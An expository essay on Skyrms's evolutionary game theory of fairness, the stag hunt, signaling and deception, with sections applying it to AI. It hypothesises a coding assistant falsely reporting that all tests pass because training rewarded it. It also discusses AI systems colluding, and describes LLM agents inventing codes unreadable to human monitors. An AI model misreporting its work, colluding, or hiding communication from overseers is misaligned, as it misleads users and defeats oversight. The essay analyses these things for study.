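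Correlation hurts greedy people, who get nothing when they meet each other, so the stable mix of greedy and modest people shifts towards the modest until both types earn 1/3 again. A fair newcomer meets another fair person with probability r, which adds r/2 to its average payoff, and still gets 1/4 from its meetings with modest people. Its total, 1/4 + r/2, is more than 1/3 once r exceeds 1/6. Skyrms proves in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that with r = 1/5 the fair strategy takes over from any starting point where it is present. The proof also covers any other rule under which above-average strategies grow and below-average ones shrink.

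D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why everyone should tend to meet their own kind. Fair people gain from meeting each other, but modest people have no reason to care whom they meet, and greedy people do best by avoiding each other.

The objection changes the arithmetic considerably. If only fair people seek each other out, the other two types stay evenly split, and a fair newcomer earns 1/4 + r/4. At r = 0.2 that is 0.30, which is too little for fairness to spread. If greedy people also avoid each other equally well, the mix becomes greedier, and the newcomer earns 1/4 again by Skyrms's method of calculation. In D'Arms and colleagues' simulations, the trap reappeared when only the fair sorted themselves, and its basin grew by about 67% when the greedy also avoided each other. Skyrms replied that stronger sorting of this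 kind would probably make the greedy-modest mix unstable, but D'Arms and colleagues had reported that it only enlarged the trap.

Alexander and Skyrms give a better answer with a model in which nobody chooses whom to meet. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each played the ten-dime game with the eight players around it and then copied its most successful neighbor if that neighbor had done better. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, in about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 for the replicator dynamics. It failed only when fewer than seventeen players started out fair.

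The reason is the difference in earnings at the border between a block of fair players and a region of players who demand four or six. A fair player just behind the border has eight fair neighbors and earns 40 dimes. A player on the other side who demands six gets nothing from the three fair players it faces, so it can earn at most 5 × 6 = 30. Fair players at the border therefore copy the fair players behind them and stay fair, and their rivals start to copy the fair players too. A player who demands nine can do better for a while, earning up to 45 among neighbors who demand one. But its neighbors then copy it, and players who demand nine get nothing from each other, so fair players soon regain the places they lost.

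In a further test, Alexander and Skyrms gave each player new random "neighbors" every generation. Fair division then won only 68–70% of 10,000 runs, so the result depends on having lasting neighbors. Staying put and copying those nearby is enough to produce the correlation that the book had assumed. This is a plausible picture of small early communities, though it doesn't show that human fairness began this way.

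### Does this explain justice, or justify it?

D'Arms and colleagues also doubt that our ancestors often faced anything like the cake game, which needs a referee who takes the cake away when the demands are too high. They grant that the game could represent food that spoils while people argue, or a joint project that never starts because people can't agree how to share the proceeds. Skyrms thinks the game is at least as important for a theory of the social contract as the prisoner's dilemma.

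In *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, Neil Tennant argues that the results are very different if the strategies have a genetic basis and the population reproduces sexually. This is a serious problem if the model is meant to describe biological evolution, but not if it is meant to describe people imitating each other.

Even a perfect explanation of why people split cakes equally wouldn't show that they *ought* to. The same dynamics also produce greedy-modest populations, and nobody thinks stability makes a division just. Axtell, Epstein and Young found in a related model that if players carry arbitrary visible tags, one group can end up regularly demanding more from the other.

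Skyrms presents his account as "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice", not as a justification. When Alexander and Skyrms call the equal split fair, they appeal to two independent principles: people in the same position should get the same, and a division is unjust if another would make everyone better off. It is sensible to separate explanation from justification in this way, but the simulations contain no argument for those principles that would answer someone who rejects them.

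### Selection and the evidential formula

In "Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision" (1994), Skyrms noticed that correlation changes the formula for a strategy's success in a familiar way. With random meetings, the average payoff of strategy A weights each possible partner B by B's share of the population:

Σ p(B) · payoff of A against B

With correlated meetings, the weight must be the probability of meeting B *given* that one plays A:

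Σ p(B | A) · payoff of A against B

This has the same form as expected utility in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the standard statement of evidential decision theory.

The difference between random and correlated pairing matters most in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Let x be the share of the population that helps, and let r measure the correlation in pairing, from 0 when pairing is random to 1 when individuals meet only their own type. Helpers then earn 3(x + r(1 − x)) − 1 on average, and non-helpers earn 3x(1 − r). Helpers earn 3r − 1 more than non-helpers, so helping spreads whenever r exceeds 1/3. This is a form of the biologist William Hamilton's rule that altruism spreads when the benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost.

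The formula describes how types multiply, not how an individual should choose, so it does not support evidential decision theory. Selection favors any trait correlated with success, whether or not a helper's own act *causes* its partner to help. But once two individuals meet, each one's partner is already a helper or not, and refusing to help saves 1 in either case. D'Arms and colleagues credit the philosopher Elliott Sober with the point that cooperation can evolve in a single-round prisoner's dilemma even though defecting remains the rational choice. An evidential decision theorist would dispute that defecting is rational, but on grounds unrelated to evolution.

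Skyrms's result is more useful for predicting which AI systems we will get than for advising a system that is already running. Some people argue that similar AI systems should cooperate with each other because their choices are correlated. The result does not support that as advice to a running system, where the old disagreement about the twin prisoner's dilemma still applies. But it does help predict what selection will produce. If developers score each candidate by how well it does with copies of itself and keep the best, r is effectively 1 and helpers win, but if they score each candidate against a random mix of the others, r is 0 and helpers lose. A developer worried about collusion between AI systems should therefore look at how candidates are matched during selection, as well as the decision theory the systems claim to follow.

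### The stag hunt

Skyrms came to think that philosophers had paid too much attention to the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), an address that became the opening chapter of his 2004 book, he recommends studying a game based on a story by Rousseau. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A stag hunter gets 4 if the other also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always gets 3.

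The stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. A player has no incentive to switch to hare if the other hunts stag, but hunting stag requires trusting the other to do the same. If a share x of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4x on average, so hunting stag does better than hunting hare only when x is above 3/4. Under the replicator dynamics, a population of hare hunters never reaches that share.

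Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms uses a dilemma that pays 3 each for cooperating, 2 each for defecting, and 4 to a lone defector, who leaves the cooperator with 1. After each round there is a 60% chance of another. Suppose that the only strategies are to defect always, or to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. The total payoffs to the player on the left are:

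| | Other retaliates | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

Cooperating is now the best response to a retaliator, but it is the better choice overall only if the chance of meeting one is above 2/3. The prospect of future rounds removes the temptation to defect, but players must still trust each other to cooperate.

Random experiments favored fair division in the cake game, but in the stag hunt they favor hunting hare. More than three quarters of a population of hare hunters must switch before hunting stag does better than hunting hare, while a population of stag hunters turns to hare once just over a quarter switch. When experiments are rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare.

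Playing only with neighbors doesn't necessarily help cooperation either. If hunters stand in a circle and each plays with the two beside them, a stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbor earns 4 from the two games but could earn 6 by switching to hare. Hare hunting therefore spreads around the circle. The economist Glenn Ellison found that such a population reaches its long-run state faster than one with random meetings, but that state is still hare hunting. Skyrms found a more hopeful arrangement, in which everyone interacts only with one central figure who rarely changes strategy. The group copies that person's switches and spends about half its time hunting stag.

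Things improve further if people can choose their partners. In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (2000), Skyrms and Pemantle give each agent a starting weight of 1 for every other agent. Agents visit others with probabilities proportional to these weights, and after each meeting, an agent adds its payoff to its partner's weight. A stag hunter gets nothing from a hare hunter, so that weight stays at 1 while its weights for other stag hunters grow. Hare hunters get the same payoff from any partner, but they also end up with other hare hunters because stag hunters stop visiting them. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives a proof that the two groups separate completely in the long run.

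Once the stag hunters have found each other, each earns 4 while the hare hunters earn 3. If agents occasionally imitate the most successful member of the group, everyone eventually hunts stag. This works only if agents learn whom to meet faster than they change strategy. If they change strategy while meetings are still random, hare hunting usually wins. If agents choose the best response to their last partner instead of imitating, the group divides permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet. Long-run results can also be a poor guide to earlier behavior, since Skyrms and Pemantle found in a simpler model that a group of three could still be far from its final pattern after 1,000 rounds.

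Signals can also move a population from hunting hare to hunting stag, even if they have no prior meaning and sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff. Suppose that everyone hunts hare and ignores signals. A newcomer sends a signal that nobody else uses, hunts stag with anyone who sends it back, and hunts hare with everyone else. It gets 3 with the residents and 4 with other newcomers of its type, so it does better than the residents however rare it is. A hare hunter who faked the signal would get 3 when meeting a newcomer, while an honest sender would get 4.

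In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player benefits from faking the signal, and fakers eventually make it useless. Cooperators can then start again with an unused signal. Accordingly, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms found in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* (2011) that cooperation does better in finite populations when more signals are available. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, including Skyrms, extended this work to larger groups that need a minimum number of participants in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (2015). They found that signaling helped most when coordinated action was most needed.

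### Populations of artificial agents

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, by Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni, uses this kind of model to study when AI developers will follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. In the model, cooperation is most likely in small groups where developers give up little by following the guidelines and the perceived risk of failure is high.

Research on cooperative AI mostly studies the agents themselves. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes and colleagues, sets out an agenda for the field and groups the abilities agents need under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Skyrms's models are relevant to several of these, but the stag hunt is a standard game, and a paper can use it without drawing on his work.

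In *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones*, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer trained reinforcement learners on stag hunts. Learners that each pursued their own reward often settled for the safe option. Making even one agent also value its partner's reward raised the chance of a good outcome. With Skyrms's payoffs, an agent that cares equally about both rewards values a joint stag hunt at 8, joint hare hunting at 6, and a mismatch at 3. It will therefore hunt stag if it thinks its partner is more than 3/8 likely to do so, while a selfish agent's threshold is 3/4. Partner choice and signals bring stag hunters together without changing their motives, but this method changes what the agents value, which a designer of artificial agents can do directly.

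In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) tested whether language models can form a convention. A convention is one of several stable solutions to a recurring coordination problem, and each party keeps to it because others do. The experiments used groups of 24 to 200 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list, typically of ten. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own last few rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

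The groups nevertheless came to agree on a single name. Some names won far more often than expected by chance, even where individual agents had no initial preference between them, so testing an agent on its own would not have revealed the bias. A minority that always used another name could convert everyone else if it was large enough, and the size needed varied greatly between models. The experiment comes from research on "naming games" in physics and linguistics. Agreeing on a name is easier than coordinating in a stag hunt, because no name is safer than another and agents need only find out what the others are doing.

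Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added a temptation to keep resources rather than share them in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents could give away resources, which doubled in value for the recipient, and had some information about how the recipient had treated others. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn cooperated more than those running on GPT-4o. All three models are now several generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. Separate runs of the same model also had quite different outcomes, as one would expect if small early differences can put a population in one basin of attraction or another.

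## How do signals acquire meaning, and when do they deceive?

The signal that lets stag hunters recognize each other has no meaning until they start to use it. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game for studying how signals acquire meaning, and Skyrms's *Signals* (2010) is largely about how players who start with no language could learn to play it.

In a signaling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts. The simplest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Suppose Ann can see whether it is raining and can raise a red or a blue flag. Bob sees only the flag and decides whether to take an umbrella. Each gets 1 if Bob takes the umbrella in the rain or leaves it in the sun, and 0 otherwise.

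A signaling system is an equilibrium in which each state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. This game has two:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| First system | Red flag, umbrella | Blue flag, no umbrella |
| Second system | Blue flag, umbrella | Red flag, no umbrella |

Both work equally well, so the meaning of a red flag is purely conventional. There are also equilibria in which the flags mean nothing. If Ann picks flags at random, Bob gains nothing by watching them, and if Bob ignores them, Ann gains nothing by choosing carefully. Ann and Bob are then right half the time.

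Lewis assumed rational players who know a great deal about each other, but Skyrms wanted an explanation that would also work for bacteria. In a draft of *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) shows that under the replicator dynamics, almost every starting population in a simple version of this game ends up in one of the two signaling systems. He also asks whether two individuals could reach one by trial and error.

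### Learning with urns

In the learning model, Ann has one urn for rain and one for sun, each holding a red ball and a blue ball. Bob has one urn for red flags and one for blue flags, each holding an "umbrella" ball and a "no umbrella" ball. A round has four steps:

1. Nature picks rain or sun by a fair coin toss.
2. Ann draws a ball from the urn for that weather and raises a flag of that color.
3. Bob draws a ball from the urn for that flag and does what it indicates.
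4. Both put their balls back. If Bob acted correctly, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

Suppose that in the first round it rains, and by chance Ann raises the red flag and Bob takes the umbrella. Ann's rain urn now has two red balls and one blue, and Bob's red urn has two "umbrella" balls and one "no umbrella". The next time it rains, a red flag will succeed two thirds of the time and a blue flag half the time. In the sun, a red flag will succeed only a third of the time and a blue flag still half the time, so blue tends to gain there and both flags start to acquire a meaning.

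In *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues 2009), Skyrms and three coauthors proved that these learners reach a signaling system with probability 1, and are equally likely to reach either of the two. The process could otherwise come to rest only where Ann uses red in the same proportion in both kinds of weather. They showed that such states are unstable, so chance fluctuations drive the learners away from them.

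The theorem is about the long run, and some learners take a very long time. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, ran many simulations of the same game, each a million rounds long. In all but 0.3% of runs, the players succeeded in more than 80% of rounds.

### Partial pooling

With three states, three signals and three acts, success is no longer certain. The players may settle into partial pooling, where the sender uses one signal for several states. For example, the sender might use signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2, and use signals 2 and 3 interchangeably in state 3. The receiver has to guess between acts 1 and 2 after signal 1, but is always right in state 3. If the states are equally likely, the players succeed two thirds of the time.

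The players could do better by using the spare signal, but neither can raise the success rate by changing strategy alone. For example, if only the sender changes and starts using signal 2 for state 2, the receiver will respond with act 3, and the success rate will fall to one half.

In *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, Barrett and Zollman (2008) ran urn learning 1,000 times for each size of game, with a million rounds per run. It failed to come close to perfect signaling in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight, though most of the failed eight-state runs had a success rate above 75%.

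Unequal probabilities can cause signaling to fail even with two states. If it rains 90% of the time, Bob can take an umbrella every day and be right on 90% of days. Both flags then become associated with rain, and nothing undoes the habit because failures on sunny days don't remove any balls.

Forgetting helps learners signal better. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure, the share of eight-state runs that came close to perfect signaling rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved for any number of states and signals that the original urn learners improve on average and that their payoff converges. But these learners may keep synonyms (several signals for one state) and bottlenecks (one signal for several states). The theorem rules out only links between a state and a signal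 that are part of both a synonym and a bottleneck, and the three-state example above has no such link.

### How much a signal conveys

Skyrms measures what a signal conveys by how much it changes the probability of each state. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, gives the formula for the amount of information in a signal m:

Σ P(s | m) · log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)]

Here P(s) is the probability of state s before the signal, and P(s | m) is its probability after signal m. Suppose rain and sun are equally likely, and a red flag raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8. Rain contributes 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 = 0.54, and sun contributes 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = −0.26. The flag therefore carries about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a flag that made either state certain.

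A flag that made *sun* 80% likely would also carry 0.28 bits, so the amount of information alone doesn't determine what a signal means. Skyrms defines a signal's content as the full list of changes in probability, with one logarithm per state. The red flag's content is +0.68 for rain and −1.32 for sun. If a signal rules out a state, the entry for that state is minus infinity. An ordinary proposition, which rules out some possibilities and leaves others open, is a special case of this kind of content.

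Signals can be fully informative and still lead to the wrong action. If Bob took the umbrella only when it was sunny, the flags could still carry a full bit about the weather and a full bit about what Bob will do, but he would be wrong every day.

### Misinformation and deception

Skyrms defines deception using the same changes in probability. A signal is misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deception if it is sent systematically and "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver" (quoted in Fallis and Lewis, *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*). The definition doesn't require beliefs or intentions, so it can apply to insects.

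Skyrms's example of deception is the female *Photuris* firefly, which imitates the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eats the males that come. Zack M. Davis, who writes on the rationalist forum LessWrong, gives a similar case with numbers in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*. Suppose that a patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. As long as only mates flash, a flash always means a mate. When the first predator copies the flash, the approaching male's probability that a predator is there falls from 1/6 to 0, and the predator eats him. This is plainly deception by Skyrms's definition.

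If the males then adapt to every predator flashing, a flash raises the probability of a mate to 2/3 and that of a predator to 1/3. When a predator flashes, it makes the truth, that a predator is present, more probable. But it also raises the probability of a mate, which is false, so Skyrms still counts it as deception.

This part of the definition causes trouble, because a signal can raise the probability of a false state even when it is as accurate as the code allows. Suppose monkeys have one alarm call for leopards and snakes and another for eagles, and all three are equally likely. When a snake appears, the correct call raises the probability of a leopard from 1/3 to 1/2. That makes it misinformation, though the monkeys have no better call. It isn't deception, because the caller gains nothing at the others' expense. But Skyrms does find deception in a game with the same kind of code and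 partly conflicting interests (the sender's payoff comes first):

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. After the shared signal, the receiver's best choice is act 3, which gives it a certain payoff of 8, while guessing between acts 1 and 2 has an expected payoff of only 5. In state 2, the sender therefore gets 10 and the receiver gets 8. If the receiver knew the state, the sender would get 2 and the receiver would get 10.

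Fallis and Lewis object that nobody has been misled. If a ball is under one of three cups and you find the third cup empty, the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is also empty, so its probability has risen falsely, but you have only learned something true. Peter Godfrey-Smith had made a similar objection in a review of *Signals*, writing that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". The objection also undermines Skyrms's reply to Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible, because Skyrms's counterexample is a variant of this game in which every signal works by ruling out a false state.

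The receiver in this game even gains from the sender's code. Without signals, its best choice is act 2, worth 6.7 on average, but with this code it averages 8.7. Manolo Martínez has argued that single signals should not be called deceptive when they belong to a code that serves both sides. Davis discusses this argument in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021) and accepts that "lying" may be the wrong word, but still wants to distinguish signals shaped to reflect the world from signals shaped to control other people's decisions.

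Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They accept that, on this definition, the predator's flash stops being deceptive once the males have adapted, and call it merely sneaky. But this verdict depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If the only question is whether there is a mate, the flash lowers the probability of the true answer, "no", from 2/3 to 1/3. A commenter on Davis's first post gives a human example. Suppose honest good people and honest evil people each make up 49% of the population, and the remaining 2% are evil people who lie. When a liar claims to be good, the probability that you have met an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, but the probability that you have met a good person rises from 49% to 96%. It would be odd to deny that the liar has deceived you.

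Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. He compares the sender's payoff with what the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their examples, the sender gets 4 from a misleading signal, 0 if the receiver knows the truth, and 12 from a signal that gives the receiver no information. The misleading signal passes Skyrms's test, but selection would gradually eliminate it in favor of the uninformative one. The benefit was supposed to explain why the sender keeps misleading others, but it doesn't explain that in this example.

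Skyrms and Barrett come closest to a reply in their 2019 paper, though they are responding to Godfrey-Smith and another critic, Jonathan Birch, and do not cite Fallis and Lewis. They distinguish a signal's meaning from the information it carries, and argue that the meaning comes from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. Among *Photinus* fireflies, the flash means that a receptive *Photinus* female is present, so it is false when a predator sends it, however well the males have adapted. If we took it to mean "a mate or a predator", it could never be false, and the same reasoning would make human lies impossible.

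This is a better account of the firefly than either of the earlier ones. It doesn't help with the three-state game, where nobody uses the shared signal to mean state 1 alone. Skyrms and Barrett also concede that, under their proposal, a signal has no meaning when there are no suitable situations of common interest.

They add a model of how lying could develop, based on capuchin monkeys that give false alarm calls to scare others away from food. Two urn learners first learn an honest alarm code. The sender then gets two more urns, one for ordinary occasions and one for safe chances to deceive, and can learn to send the predator signal when there is no predator. In simulations where a quarter of all rounds were safe chances, lies succeeded on about 90% of them, and the code remained useful the rest of the time. When safe chances were much more common, lying destroyed the meaning of the signals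 it depended on.

### Deception by language models

AI researchers seem to have made little direct use of Skyrms's definition of deception, but it is easy to apply. Suppose a coding assistant reports that its program has passed every test, and the report raises the user's estimate that the program works from 60% to 90%. If the program is broken, the report has lowered the probability the user gives to the truth from 40% to 10%, so it is misinformation. If the assistant simply makes occasional mistakes, the report is only misinformation. But if training rewarded reports of success without checking them, the false reports persist because of that reward, and they harm the user. They are then deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and by Fallis and Lewis's stricter standard, whether or not the assistant has beliefs or intentions.

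In *AI Deception* (2023), Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition would probably also cover the rewarded reports. A chatbot that keeps its users happy with false praise is deceptive under this definition if the users believe the praise, but not under Skyrms's if they lose nothing.

Other researchers say that deception requires intention, which they define by the agent's behavior. On their account, an agent believes something if it acts as though it were certain of it, and it intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for acting. The coding assistant would then be deceptive only if it reports success *in order to* make the user accept that the program works. A useful test is whether it would still report success to someone who could see the test results. If it would, the false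 report may be only a habit from training.

In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) says that deception requires at least the ability to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. Systems that meet this requirement differ on five dimensions, including skill and awareness of their situation. The assistant would meet it only if its reports served a goal of its own, and a reward during training doesn't by itself establish that they do.

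Thormann (2026) argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that definitions based on observable behavior don't consistently separate deception from error, and that researchers should also look at internal mechanisms. Skyrms's requirement that the sender benefit does separate them, but applying it requires knowing what training rewarded, which outsiders often don't know.

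Skyrms and Barrett's later account has an advantage when users have learned that the assistant's reports are worthless. The reports then no longer change anyone's probabilities, so a definition of deception based on those changes no longer applies to them. On the later account, "all tests passed" is still false, because the phrase got its meaning from people who wanted to inform each other.

### Codes invented by artificial agents

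Researchers in emergent communication study how artificial agents develop their own codes. In much of this work, neural networks that start with no language play Lewis's game. A central question is whether the codes are compositional, meaning that the parts of a message contribute separately to the meaning of the whole.

In one game that Freeborn studies within Skyrms's framework, a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the garment and another the color. An ordinary urn receiver has a separate urn for each pair of signals, so it learns the pairs as four unrelated codewords. If the garment signal is lost, it cannot use the color signal. Freeborn's alternative receiver learns from each signal separately, as a simple neural network might. If it gets only "red", it can still rule out the two blue outfits.

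Agents can also succeed without understanding each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied simple learners. The sender never sees what the receiver does, only whether it earned a reward. Pairs always learned to coordinate, but the two agents sometimes interpreted the signals differently, and those agents then failed with new partners. Shared interpretations were guaranteed only when at least three agents all interacted with each other.

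Language models are a different case because they already know a language. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) cites Skyrms and reports an experiment in which two copies of GPT-5.4-mini played a signaling game for 200 rounds. In each round, the sender used a short string of arbitrary letters to describe one of eight objects, which differed in color, shape and size. The receiver then picked from four candidates, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Every agent saw its last 20 rounds, and some also kept a private notebook.

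With 27 possible messages, agents with and without notebooks both reached about 66% accuracy. Agents without notebooks often used one message for several objects, much as in partial pooling, and the receiver relied on the list of candidates to tell the objects apart. Agents that kept a fixed list of codes did worse, at 53%, because outdated entries piled up. This fits Barrett and Zollman's finding that forgetting helps.

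The notebook's effect depended on the number of possible messages. With three-letter messages, agents with notebooks improved from 40% accuracy with 8 possible messages to 90% with 125, the largest set. Agents without notebooks did best with a moderate number and then got worse. Talebirad and colleagues ran most of these settings only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Unlike Skyrms's learners, the agents also had English descriptions of the objects, and the sender had instructions to give different objects different codes.

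*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harder task. One agent could see a sick alien's symptoms, and the other had the instructions for treating it. Every character they sent used up time. There were 120 runs of 15 rounds each, divided among GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The agents had a budget of either 150 or 2,000 characters, and in half the runs they could discuss their performance freely between rounds.

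When the agents had a tight budget and time for discussion, their messages became unreadable to humans. The messages' average perplexity, which measures how poorly a model of English predicts a text, rose from about 320 to 1,700. Heavily abbreviated English would also score high, but the agents could produce and understand combinations they had never used before, which suggests that their code was a real system. The weaker models Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B did not invent such codes, though weaker models could learn an existing one by watching others use it.

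The discussions are the clearest departure from Skyrms. Argiento and colleagues note that players who can confer will agree on a code. They exclude this from their model because they want to explain how signaling could begin without a language. The GlossoGen agents could settle their conventions in English, and they already had concepts for what they needed to describe. These experiments therefore show how agents build a new code from an existing language, but they don't show how meaning begins. The difference may be one of degree, since the abstract of *Naturalizing Natural Salience* (2026), on PhilPeople, suggests that a meaning can be more or less conventional, depending on whether some signals already stood out when the process began.

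Skyrms's measure of content could still help an observer monitor such agents. It requires only a record of which messages they send in which states, so the observer could estimate what a recurring message conveys without being able to read it. A compositional code makes this harder, because agents can send a combination that is not in the record, and the observer must first work out what its parts mean.
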